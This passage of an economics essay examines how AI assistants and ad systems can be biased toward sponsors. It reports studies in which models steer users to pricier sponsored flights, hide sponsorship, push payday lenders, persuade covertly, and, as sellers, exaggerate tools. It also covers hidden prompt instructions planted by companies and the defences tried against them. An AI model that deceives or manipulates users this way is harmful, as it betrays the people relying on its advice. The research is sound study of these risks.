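Advertising auctions are much harder to observe. Google estimates that its exchange handles 55 million requests per second, and each bidder sees only a small part of what happens. Justice Department lawyers warned that Google could manipulate its algorithms "in ways too difficult to detect", as ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) reports. Google has promised to disclose how its auctions work, but this will help only if the monitor can also check that the auctions follow the rules it discloses. The monitor needs access to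 the code and the full records to do that, which is why the dispute over the monitor's powers matters. There was also evidence at trial that whenever Google dropped an unpopular policy, it found a new way to favour itself, so a monitor who checks only for known tactics would miss new ones.

Nobody has measured the effects of separation on these platforms, because no court or regulator has yet imposed it on any of them. By Law360's count, US agencies have lost all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies. Separation would remove the reason to favour an affiliated business, so regulators would have less to detect. But the mediator still would not be neutral, because an independent exchange that took a percentage of each sale would gain from higher prices.

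The case for separation is stronger for Google's advertising exchange than for Amazon's store. Amazon's own products can force other sellers to lower their prices, and shoppers would lose that benefit if Amazon had to stop selling them. Google's ownership of the exchange adds no such competing product. It may make the system run more smoothly, and a breakup could be costly and disruptive, as Google argued in court. But favouritism is much harder to detect in an auction that takes milliseconds than in a list of search results, so restrictions on Google's conduct are less likely to be enough.

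## Do AI assistants steer users toward whoever pays?

An AI assistant is harder to monitor than Amazon's search rankings because it writes a new answer for each user and may mention only one option. It mediates between the user and the sellers. The user privately tells it what she wants, sellers supply prices and descriptions, and it recommends something she is free to ignore. The operator, the company that deploys the assistant and writes its instructions, may earn money from some of those sellers. Steering means moving the user's choice toward an option that pays the operator or its sponsor.

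Suppose a traveller asks a booking site's assistant for a flight from New York to Mumbai. The operator's interest can enter in at least five places:

1. The assistant may retrieve only some of the available flights.
2. It may list the sponsor's flight first.
3. It may describe that flight more warmly than the others.
4. It may leave out a price, or the fact that the airline is paying.
5. Before it recommends anything, it may ask only questions whose answers favour the sponsor.

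The order of listings probably matters less when software reads them. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, find that AI shopping agents inspect more listings than people do and are less likely to skip one because it ranks low. Paying for a high position therefore gets a seller less when an agent does the shopping, which makes the other four routes more attractive.

### What models do when an operator asks them to favour a sponsor

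Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 language models, most of them as the assistant on a flight-booking site. The operator's instructions named three sponsoring airlines and asked the model to favour them. One version told it to "try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners". The sponsors' tickets cost between \$1,200 and \$1,500, almost twice as much as an otherwise similar flight. The customer's message included hints that they were well off or struggling financially.

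Most models often recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time. The models generally recommended it less often to customers who seemed poor. Only 8 of the 23 models recommended it to them more than half of the time, but all except Gemini 3 Pro (0%) and Claude 4.5 Opus (27%) did so at least 30% of the time. Letting a model reason before it answered raised the rate for well-off customers by about 17 percentage points and had no clear overall effect for poor ones. Two other wordings of the instruction gave similar results.

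The researchers also varied the customer's wealth and the site's commission, which was 1%, 10% or 20% of the ticket price. They fitted each model's choices to the formula

$$P(\text{recommends sponsor})=\sigma\Big(\alpha-\beta\,\frac{c_s-c_n}{w}+\gamma\,r\,c_s\Big).$$

Here $c_s$ and $c_n$ are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, $w$ is the customer's wealth, $r$ is the commission rate, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. A model with a high $\beta$ recommends the sponsored flight less often when the extra cost is large compared with the customer's wealth, and a model with a high $\gamma$ recommends it more often when the site earns more. Most models had a positive $\beta$, but $\gamma$ was less consistent and often close to zero. For example, Gemini 3 Pro had a $\beta$ of 2.57 and a $\gamma$ of 0.01.

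In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, a human adviser's slant depends on the gap between two commissions. The language models instead responded mostly to the operator's request and much less to the amount of money at stake, although those that nearly always recommended the sponsor had little room to recommend it more often. A cap on commissions would therefore do little to change a language model's behaviour directly, but it might still influence the operator, who decides whether to make the request.

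Models sometimes recommended the sponsored ticket even when the customer could not afford it. On average, they did so 21% of the time when the customer could afford only the cheaper ticket and 32% of the time when the customer could afford neither.

In a second test, the customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, and the model could either book it or bring up a sponsored alternative. GPT 5.1 brought up the alternative 88% of the time across all conditions, and 94% of the time when it reasoned first and the customer seemed poor. Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. No model misstated a fact about either flight, but many left facts out. On average, the models failed to mention the sponsorship in 65% of the answers that brought up the sponsored flight, which Wu and colleagues think might break American rules on deceptive advertising. They left out the price in 21% of those answers.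 Most of the models that often omitted the price were older or weaker, but Qwen 3 Next, a more recent Chinese model, omitted it 24% of the time.

Two further tests covered services that the user didn't need or that were likely to cause harm. In one, a student asked for help with a maths problem that the model could easily solve, and the sponsor was a study service. In the other, a person in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the sponsor was a payday lender, which makes short-term loans at very high cost. The models had instructions to promote the sponsor only when necessary for the user's benefit. Every model tried to solve the maths problem, but many then advertised the study service.

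| Model | Praises the sponsored flight more | Doesn't say it is sponsored | Promotes the study service | Promotes the payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 93–97% | 35–38% | 47% | 60% or more |
| GPT 5.1 | 18–43% | 81–84% | 0% | 60% or more |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3–34% | 65–74% | 39% | 60% or more |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0% | 100% | 25% | 0–1% |

The first two columns cover answers that brought up the sponsored flight after reasoning, and the ranges cover poorer and richer customers. None of these models did well on every measure. For instance, Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended the payday lender, but it never told these customers that the flight was sponsored.

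The figures for praise are probably the least reliable, because the researchers used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge which flight an answer favoured. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked eight newer models to compare pairs of answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Even the most consistent models reversed about a quarter of their verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Comparing ad placement is a subtler task than spotting praise, but these reversals are still a reason to treat the praise figures as approximate.

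### Obeying the operator and going further

*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked \$1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, argues that the study shows only that language models follow instructions, which is usually what we want from them. It also objects that the researchers treat the cheapest flight as the best one, when a richer traveller may well pay more for a better airline.

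The second complaint has limited force. The researchers picked the sponsoring airlines at random, so the quality of particular airlines can't explain why models favoured sponsors so often. It might explain part of the difference between rich and poor customers.

The first complaint is largely right about the flight recommendations, because the operator asked the models to favour certain airlines and they did. It is less convincing about the rest. Nobody told the models to hide the sponsorship, yet most of them usually did, though View from the Wing replies that the customers never asked about it. In the tests with the study service and the payday lender, the instructions allowed the models to promote the service only if the user needed it. A student who has just received a full solution doesn't need a study service, and a person in financial trouble rarely needs a payday loan. The models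 that promoted these services either ignored the condition or applied it very loosely.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether an operator could undo the steering. They kept the request to favour sponsors but added an instruction to act only for the customer, only for the company, or for both equally. Most models moved in the expected direction, but many didn't put the customer first completely even when told to. In all but one case, GPT 5.1 and GPT 5 Mini recommended the sponsor much more under each of the three instructions, even the one to act only for the customer, and often did so over 90% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended reasoning recommended the sponsor much less under all three.

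Davood Wadi and Yu Ma have studied the same issue in shopping agents by varying whom the agent acts for. Their main finding is the original title of their 2026 paper, "Role Assignment Induces Sponsorship Bias in LLM Recommenders". The bias comes from the agent's role, which the operator normally assigns and the user normally can't see. A shopper may assume that a store's assistant works for her when its instructions make it the store's salesperson.

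One sentence from an operator was therefore enough to make most of these models steer users, and adding a second did not reliably stop them. But all 23 models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may behave differently. The researchers also influenced the models only through instructions, and an operator that trained a model to sell might get effects that are stronger or harder to detect.

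### Steering by choosing the questions

An operator can steer users without interfering in the recommendation. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, built a small artificial market to show how. Each case has two products with three features and a simulated shopper with fixed private tastes. GPT-6 Sol, a much newer model than those in the flight tests, asks the shopper to compare two features, and the shopper answers honestly. A separate recommender, which has no information about who the sponsor is, then chooses a product using the answer and the product data.

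In one case, two pairs of headphones both score 6 out of 10 for battery life. The first pair costs 103 and scores 4 for comfort and 9 on another feature. The second costs 114 and scores 10 for comfort and 4 on that other feature. Suppose the maker of the second pair is the sponsor, and the assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?"

| Shopper's weights (unmentioned feature, comfort, battery) | Answer | Recommendation | Value of first pair | Value of second pair |
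|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68, 0.22, 0.10 | Comfort | Second pair | 0.760 | 0.525 |
| 0.22, 0.68, 0.10 | Comfort | Second pair | 0.530 | 0.801 |

Both shoppers tell the truth, and the recommender makes the best recommendation it can from the information it has. The second shopper gets the right headphones, but the first gets the wrong ones because the assistant never asked about the feature she cares about most. Someone who read her conversation afterwards couldn't tell which kind of shopper she was, so the recommendation has an innocent explanation, which any undetectable deviation must have.

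Li compared three kinds of instruction to the questioner in 40 cases. With a neutral instruction, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time. The rate was the same with a mild instruction, in which the questioner was told that the platform would benefit from selling the sponsored product but that it should remain helpful. The rate rose to 70% with an explicit instruction to ask about the sponsor's main strength and leave out its rival's. The explicit instruction made 12 of the 40 shoppers worse off and none better off.

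Checking only the final recommendation would miss this steering. An AI judge reviewed 20 of the conversations with targeted questions and found every recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said, although five were clearly worse for the shopper than the best available choice. The judge also noticed that all 20 questions had skipped the main trade-off between the products, so an auditor who reads the questions too has a good chance of catching the steering, especially over many conversations. Adding a second, neutral question removed almost all of the harm, though asking a neutral question in the first place worked just as well.

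The shoppers and their tastes are invented, and all the products follow one template, so we can learn little about real shops from the size of the effect. The mild instruction failed here, although mild instructions had large effects in the flight tests. Newer models may be less susceptible to such instructions, or a model may be less likely to turn a vague hint into a slanted question than into a slanted recommendation. Testing GPT-6 Sol on the flight task would help distinguish these explanations.

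### How ChatGPT chooses advertisements

Both studies involve made-up operators. The most important real operator is OpenAI, which began showing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), logged-in adults on the Free plan or the cheap Go plan may see ads, while users on more expensive plans don't. OpenAI doesn't show ads to people who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18, and it keeps ads away from the topics of health, mental health and politics. Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages.

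ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. In May, OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) announced a self-service system that lets advertisers bid for clicks. By the end of August, ads were earning at a rate of \$1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By late October, they had reached 89 countries.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) and Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describe the selection process, which runs separately from the system that writes the reply:

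1. Software turns the conversation into search queries and numerical summaries, and uses them to find ads that might match.
2. A language model interprets the conversation, including earlier messages, and nominates candidates.
3. An auction decides which ad appears.

OpenAI labels ads as sponsored and separates them from the answer. Depending on the user's settings, it may choose ads using the user's past chats and responses to earlier ads. Advertisers don't see the conversations and receive only totals, such as the number of clicks.

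How often ChatGPT users see ads depends on what they talk about. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows*, reports on data from American desktop users. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, conduct a large-scale analysis of who sees ads on the two cheapest plans. These differences matter for incentives as well as fairness. If a conversation about games earns money and one about health doesn't, OpenAI gains when users talk more about games, even if no advertiser influences an answer.

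### What the auctions reward

OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* describes the auction as "relevance-weighted" and second-price, and suggests a starting maximum bid of \$3 to \$5 per click. Such an auction usually multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the ad with the highest result wins. The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Suppose a bakery course bids \$5 with a relevance of 0.4, and a meal kit bids \$3 with a relevance of 0.8. The meal kit wins by 2.4 to 2.0 and pays \$2.50 per click, because $2.50\times0.8=2.0$.

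The weights help users to the extent that they keep out ads unrelated to the conversation, but a relevant ad may still be a bad deal. Suppose two equally relevant meal kits each cost \$20 to supply, and one sells for \$50 and the other for \$30. If one click in ten leads to a sale, the first seller can afford to bid \$3 per click and the second only \$1. The more expensive kit wins unless its price puts off at least two thirds of the people who would otherwise buy it. This is a case of conflicting payoffs in de Cornière and Taylor's sense.

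Advertisers have to trust the auctioneer about rival bids, as in any sealed second-price auction, and also about the relevance scores. If OpenAI secretly lowered the meal kit's score from 0.8 to 0.7, the kit would still win, but its advertiser would pay \$2.86. Nothing suggests that OpenAI does this, but the advertiser would have no easy way to find out.

A different kind of auction would sell space inside the answer. *Sponsored Question Answering* (2024) is an early study of such auctions. In a simple version, the operator compares several possible answers, each featuring a different sponsor or none, and picks the one that maximizes the sponsor's payment plus $k$ times the answer's value to the user. Suppose a user asks for a hotel. A sponsor would pay \$8 to have its hotel recommended, but the best hotel is worth \$20 more to her than the sponsor's. The operator recommends the sponsor's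 hotel whenever $k$ is below 0.4. The user would then get the worse hotel even if every advertiser bid honestly and the operator followed its rule exactly.

Such a design depends on how the operator measures value to the user. Li points out that auctions meant to preserve quality score an answer by how close its meaning is to that of the answer without ads, not by whether the user benefits. Swapping one hotel's name for another leaves most of an answer unchanged but costs this user \$20. Li also cites results on auctions for sponsored questions, by Kshipra Bhawalkar, Alexandros Psomas and Di Wang, as a reason to look at what an assistant asks. If the winner could choose a question that hid a rival's strengths, the auction would be selling the kind of influence that worked on the simulated shoppers.

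### How much separation protects users

OpenAI says that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". If so, ChatGPT's ads are much less worrying than the behaviour in the flight tests, because users can ignore a labelled box below an answer but may not know when the answer itself favours a sponsor. Whether people notice labels, and how much paid persuasion changes their choices, are separate questions. Ai and colleagues cite OpenAI and Perplexity, another AI search company, as examples of leaving the answer unchanged and adding the ad separately. Google shows ads within AI Overviews, the AI summaries in its search results, and in its conversational AI Mode. *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) reports counts of these ads across five shopping categories.

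In the human part of *LLMAdBench*, annotators compared ads placed before an answer, at two points within it, or after it. They tended to like an answer less when the ad was placed more visibly, and labelling the ad as sponsored shifted their preference toward ads after the answer. Advertisers want visibility, so an operator has a reason to move ads upward over time or to prefer weaker labels.

Advertising also helps pay for the service that most users get for free. In October 2025, ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, of whom a reported 35 million, or about 4%, subscribed to the Plus or Pro plans, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. Most of the others would presumably get a worse service if nobody paid for it. So far, though, ads cover only a small part of OpenAI's costs. Its computing cost an estimated \$9 billion or more in 2025, about nine times its annualized ad revenue in August.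 With over a billion weekly users, that revenue comes to less than a dollar per user per year.

These figures only partly support the defence. OpenAI took in \$20 billion in 2025, before it had any ads, and it would be reckless to risk that business for a much smaller one by secretly selling answers. But the small return per user creates strong pressure to earn more from each conversation, and if advertising becomes a large share of revenue, OpenAI will have less to lose by favouring advertisers.

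OpenAI has already changed its ad format. In August it announced plans for businesses to reach users in "more native ways", and in October OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced visual ads. The same month, MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reported that OpenAI could now rewrite advertisers' headlines to make ads more relevant. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that OpenAI has also made deals with these two advertising-technology companies to fill unused space.

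None of this breaks the promise to keep answers independent. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, Battelle (2026) found the first ads "harmless enough" but predicted that they would follow the path of Google's and Facebook's, which also began as simple sponsored links. He noted that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new formats and new ways for businesses to interact with users.

Outsiders can't easily verify the promise. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues that users without access to the training data and methods can't tell whether OpenAI has tweaked its answers to favour a product. The separate software is some reassurance, because the ad system doesn't write the reply. But OpenAI could still bias answers more slowly, by training later models on measures of success that happen to rise with ad revenue. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*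 (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, raises a similar worry about politics, where either a paying party or the model's owner might want to slant an answer. Separating ads from answers wouldn't prevent the owner from slanting them towards its own views.

Still, outsiders could learn a lot by asking ChatGPT the same shopping questions many times, before and after a company starts to advertise, on accounts with and without ads. If the company's products became more common in the answers only on accounts with ads, that would be strong evidence against OpenAI's promise. If they didn't, that would be moderately good evidence for it, though the test would miss any bias that OpenAI applied to all accounts. The flight tests can't replace this one, because they show what a model does when an operator tells it to steer users, and OpenAI says it doesn't give ChatGPT such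 instructions.

OpenAI's promise covers ChatGPT, but not every assistant that other businesses build on language models. A travel site can rent a model and give it the kind of instruction used in the flight tests. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing models to work ads into their replies lowered performance on certain benchmarks by only about 2%. Wu and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should hold websites responsible for their chatbots' behaviour, as well as the companies that make the models. This seems right, because the website chooses the instruction and collects the commission.

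Separation also works only if the user reads the answer and makes the choice. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) describes agents that compare prices, account for what the user is willing to pay, and complete the purchase with stored payment details. If such an agent buys a sponsored flight, the user may see only the receipt. A label would then have to show which cheaper flight the agent rejected and the difference in price.

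## When sellers bend an assistant without its operator's consent

OpenAI can keep advertisers away from the software that writes ChatGPT's answers, but it doesn't control the web pages and product listings that ChatGPT reads. A seller can therefore write those pages to seek a recommendation from ChatGPT without going through OpenAI. In the standard mechanism design model, such a seller misreports to the mediator. An assistant that takes product descriptions at face value fails the truth-telling constraint, because sellers gain by exaggerating.

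Sellers can reword their product descriptions to match what a model tends to choose, or plant material where the assistant will find it. Those who offer tools for AI agents can also word the tools' descriptions so that agents choose them. Some companies already plant instructions. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 31 whose links offered to summarise a page with AI but carried a hidden instruction to treat the company as a trusted source. All were real businesses, some in health and finance. Microsoft counted attempts, whose success rate varied between assistants.

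Writing for AI systems that answer questions is called generative engine optimisation, after the older search engine optimisation. Early results made it look easy. In 2024 Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues reported that stylistic changes, such as adding statistics, made a page more prominent in AI answers. *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (2024) showed that a specially constructed string of text could make a product the model had never mentioned its top recommendation.

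Ordinary rewriting did worse in a broader test, *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025), which tried existing methods on more than 1,900 queries in six areas, including news, books and retail products. Most methods had little effect. A page's position among the documents the search engine passed to the model mattered much more. The larger effects of wording come from studies in which an agent chooses directly between short listings.

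### What agents respond to

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each had to buy one. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, labels, prices and ratings to measure the effect of each.

A "Sponsored" label lowered the chance of a sale from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%. An "Overall Pick" label, which the platform awards, raised it to between 20% and 43%. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to buy a product in the middle of the top row as in the bottom right corner. But the three models preferred different columns, and an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row to the top.

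Sellers control their descriptions more easily than their labels or position. Allouah and colleagues therefore had an AI model rewrite one product's description, without inventing features, and compared 200 purchases before and after. On average, the product's market share rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buyer's model. Three quarters of the rewrites made no statistically significant difference, but a few raised the share by more than 20 points.

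Praise has a larger effect when an agent chooses between tools. In one experiment in *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026), two small OpenAI models chose between two tools for a task such as sending email. Adding several kinds of empty praise to a tool's description raised its share of choices by about 43 percentage points. A single superlative did about as well as a checkable specification. When the descriptions were identical, the models picked the first tool listed 72 percentage points more often than the second.

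Even with praise, neither model ever picked a tool that didn't cover the region or language the task required. They were worse at comparing numbers. When the praised tool's limit was too small for the job (such as 5 MB for a 300 MB file), praise raised the smaller model's rate of wrong choices from 16% to 51%.

### When every seller does it

Wang uses a simple model to explain why sellers would all add praise. Suppose two sellers offer identical tools, and praise multiplies the odds that an agent picks a tool by $\kappa$. A seller gets $\kappa/(\kappa+1)$ of the choices if only it uses praise, $1/(\kappa+1)$ if only its rival does, and half otherwise. Whatever the rival does, praise raises the seller's share by the same amount:

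$$\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+1}-\frac12=\frac12-\frac1{\kappa+1}.$$

Wang's estimates of $\kappa$ are about 23 for one model and 10 for the other, so praise gains a seller 46 or 41 points. Both sellers use it, so each still gets half of the choices but now bears the cost of the writing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

The same erosion appears in several experiments. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, tested ten models and found that a description with assertive wording beat an unedited one by 82% to 7%, but had no lead, at 37% to 38%, over one that combined several kinds of edit. In *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026), rewritten pages became steadily less visible as more rivals rewrote theirs. When 80% of rivals had done so, pages that used a single technique were less visible than an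 unedited page had been when no rivals had rewritten theirs.

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked three models to recommend one of ten skincare products with identical specifications, one from a well-known brand and nine from invented brands. They then gave some of the invented brands authoritative-sounding claims, such as a made-up clinical trial.

| Invented brands making such claims | Models recommend the well-known brand | Models recommend each brand making claims |
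|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% |

Once any brand made such claims, the models never recommended an invented brand that made none. Chu and Hou compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, but the comparison is loose because the invented brands got no recommendations when all of them held back. Apart from the effort of writing them, they are no worse off when all of them make claims. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a clearer case, from tests of manipulative web pages on Bing and Perplexity. Each of four products gained from manipulation whatever the others did, but when all four used it, the search engines recommended each of them less than when none did.

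These experiments measure what sellers gain and lose, but they can't show whether buyers lose information, because the products are mostly interchangeable. Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) test this directly in *Toolflation*. They took ten real tools that offer data from Amazon and ten that offer data from Instagram, and ran every tool on 360 questions to find out which it could answer. An AI seller then rewrote each tool's description 19 times. The seller could see an example of its own tool's output, all the current descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool. Its only instruction was to get chosen more often. AI buyers chose tools using only the descriptions.

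The researchers ran 20 such markets. All the sellers in a given market used the same model, which was one of five. The table shows the share of choices that went to the most capable tool.

| Who wrote the descriptions | Amazon | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The tools' human vendors | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 65% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 86% |
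| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 16% |

With every model, the sellers began to claim kinds of data that their tools usually failed to return. With four of the five models, the exaggeration was mild and buyers hardly suffered. The best tool often lost customers, but mostly to other capable tools. In 11 of these 16 markets, buyers got more answers at the end than at the start, because the new descriptions listed more of what each tool really did.

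With Gemini 3.8 Flash, about half of the sellers' claims did not appear in the example they were shown. The sellers also copied one another until their descriptions were nearly the same. Buyers then mostly picked whichever tool came first on the list. Their success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, where picking at random would give 28%, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram.

So when every seller optimises its text, the text can lose its information, but it doesn't have to. Cheap-talk theory predicts that it will, since every seller wants the sale whatever its tool can do. In 16 of the 20 markets, only the models' restraint prevented this, and that restraint may not survive competition. Useless tools won hundreds of sales once their sellers lied, so their vendors would have reason to switch to a model that lies more readily or to ask for more aggressive selling. In *BazaarBench* (2026),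 a simulated second-hand market, agents earned an average of \$20 a week under ordinary instructions and \$33 when told to exploit other traders. Tang and colleagues never mixed models within a market, so their results don't show whether dishonest sellers would drive out honest ones.

### Tools that carry advertisements

A tool can also slant an assistant's advice after the assistant has chosen to use it. Many agents call outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, and some of these tools return paid advertisements along with their results. In a November 2026 search, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues found evidence of such advertisements on 579 of 101,363 open servers (0.57%), and 226 of these servers returned advertisements in response to test queries (*Ads for Agents*, 2026).

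Advertising networks for AI agents exist, but on about half of the 226 servers the owners had inserted the advertisements themselves, mostly as links that earn them a commission. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 advertisements carried an explicit label, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. Many tools changed their advertisements, but not their labelling, when the query suggested the user wanted to buy something.

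The owner of such a tool is a paid mediator who handles information before it reaches the assistant. The assistant's operator may not know about the payment and can't pass on a label it never received. The practice is rare so far, though the count is a lower bound because about 160,000 other servers required a login. The count also doesn't measure how often agents use each server, so a few popular tools could matter more than the percentage suggests. Pouryousef and colleagues didn't test whether assistants repeat the advertisements to users.

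### How this differs from a bribe

When sellers manipulate an assistant without its operator's consent, the operator may lose users and gets no share of the profit, unlike one that takes a bribe. It therefore has a reason to fight the manipulation. An operator that sells advertising has a second reason, since companies that can appear in the answer for free are less likely to pay for an ad below it.

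The remedies for bribery don't carry over to manipulation. Tirole's reward for honest reporting works on a supervisor who knows the truth and is tempted to hide it, but a manipulated assistant has been misled. Sellers can also make up authoritative-sounding claims at almost no cost, and Chu and Hou estimate that such claims sway a model as much as an extra 0.17 stars in a product's rating or a 15% price cut.

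The operator's motive to defend users against manipulation is only as strong as the users' ability to notice it. Each user sees one answer and can't compare it with the one she would have got without the manipulation. A buyer whose data tool returns nothing will complain, but someone who bought a slightly worse moisturiser probably won't. Because sellers can manipulate assistants, a dishonest operator can also blame a brand if someone notices that its assistant favours that brand.

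### Which defences worked

Warnings to the assistant mostly fail. Allouah and colleagues told their shopping agents to ignore position, but this hardly reduced its effect. Wang warned five models that some tools came from commercial partners, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 became noticeably less likely to choose the promoted tool. A "Sponsored" label worked better, cutting the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 points in four of the five models. But someone has to apply the label, and the tool owners in the November census rarely did.

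Stronger models resist some tricks. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which some businesses used fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals or hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but hidden instructions often diverted all the payments made by GPT-4o and two small open models. Every model chose the first offer it received 60% to 100% of the time, so a business could win customers by replying faster, without deceiving anyone.

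Changing what the assistant reads has worked better than telling it to be careful. When Wang listed each tool's limits in a fixed format and removed the sales text, the smaller model chose correctly on 88% of tasks with numerical limits, up from 49%. Sellers can still enter false numbers, so someone has to check them. Tang and colleagues also added one sentence asking sellers to claim only what their tools returned, which was enough to make Gemini 3.8 Flash's exaggeration mild. But the vendor writes that instruction and may profit from leaving it out.

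The operator's best advantage is seeing thousands of answers, while each user sees only one. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems*, tested a way to use this advantage in a simulation with 100 websites and real search requests. Ten of the sites kept rewriting the profiles an assistant used to decide where to look. Over 60 days, these sites' exposure rose by 48.6%, and the quality of the assistant's choices fell by 1.25 points.

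The researchers then had the platform record which sites had supplied useful documents. The platform showed the assistant these records for similar requests, and skipped sites that had changed their profiles but repeatedly failed to deliver. The assistant chose better than it had before any site started rewriting its profile, and the share of unsupported claims in the profiles fell by 43.8%.

This defence has two weak points. The platform counted a document as useful if the assistant cited it, so a site that writes persuasive but wrong documents could build a good record. Sellers with bad records may also come back under new names. In a simulated market where buyers relied on reputation, *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) detected an intention to do this in 63% of its probes of AI agents, although nobody had suggested it.

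## Can the parties tell that a mediator is biased?

All four views of when a biased mediator is acceptable depend partly on whether anyone can see the bias. A mediator's leaning may do no harm, but only if the parties know about it. Changing who pays the mediator works best when someone can check its reports. Rivalry protects people who can tell good advice from bad, and a binding rule deters only violations that somebody would notice.

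People's ability to notice bias depends on what they can compare. A user who sees a single recommendation has nothing to compare it with, while a group of users can compare the recommendations they each received. An auditor can repeat a case and change only the sponsor, which is the most direct way to find out whether payment affects the recommendation.

### What shoppers notice

The best evidence on single users comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They ran two preregistered experiments, meaning that they published their predictions and methods in advance, with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and expected to receive it. Software picked a fifth of the books shown at random and treated them as sponsored. Participants used either a search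 engine or a chatbot, which ran on one of five leading American and Chinese language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. There were five conditions:

1. In search placement, the sponsored books came first on each page of search results.
2. In chat placement, the chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally.
3. In open persuasion, the chatbot had instructions to persuade participants to choose sponsored books.
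4. In labelled persuasion, it had the same instructions, but participants got a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book.
5. In concealed persuasion, it had instructions to persuade subtly and hide what it was doing.

Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Named books that were sponsored, among those who noticed | Detection accuracy overall |
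|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Open persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Participants choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Against that baseline, a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first had little effect, while one that argued for them had a large effect. The five models didn't differ significantly.

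The last column gives the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who noticed nothing. Under open persuasion, 22.3% of participants became suspicious, and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. The 17.9% in the last column is roughly the product of these two figures.

Suspicion is much less informative when the chatbot hides its aim. Suppose a user thinks chat placement and concealed persuasion are equally likely. If she feels steered, she should raise her probability of concealed persuasion only to 58%, because 10.7% of people feel steered even with chat placement. If she notices nothing, she should lower it only to 49%.

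However, concealment also reduced the sponsor's gains. Compared with chat placement, open persuasion raised sponsored choices by 34 points, while concealed persuasion raised them by 14, about 60% less. Concealment cut the extra detection by almost exactly the same proportion, so it seems to have worked mainly by making the chatbot steer less. An operator who fears detection therefore has some reason to steer less, even if few users detect anything.

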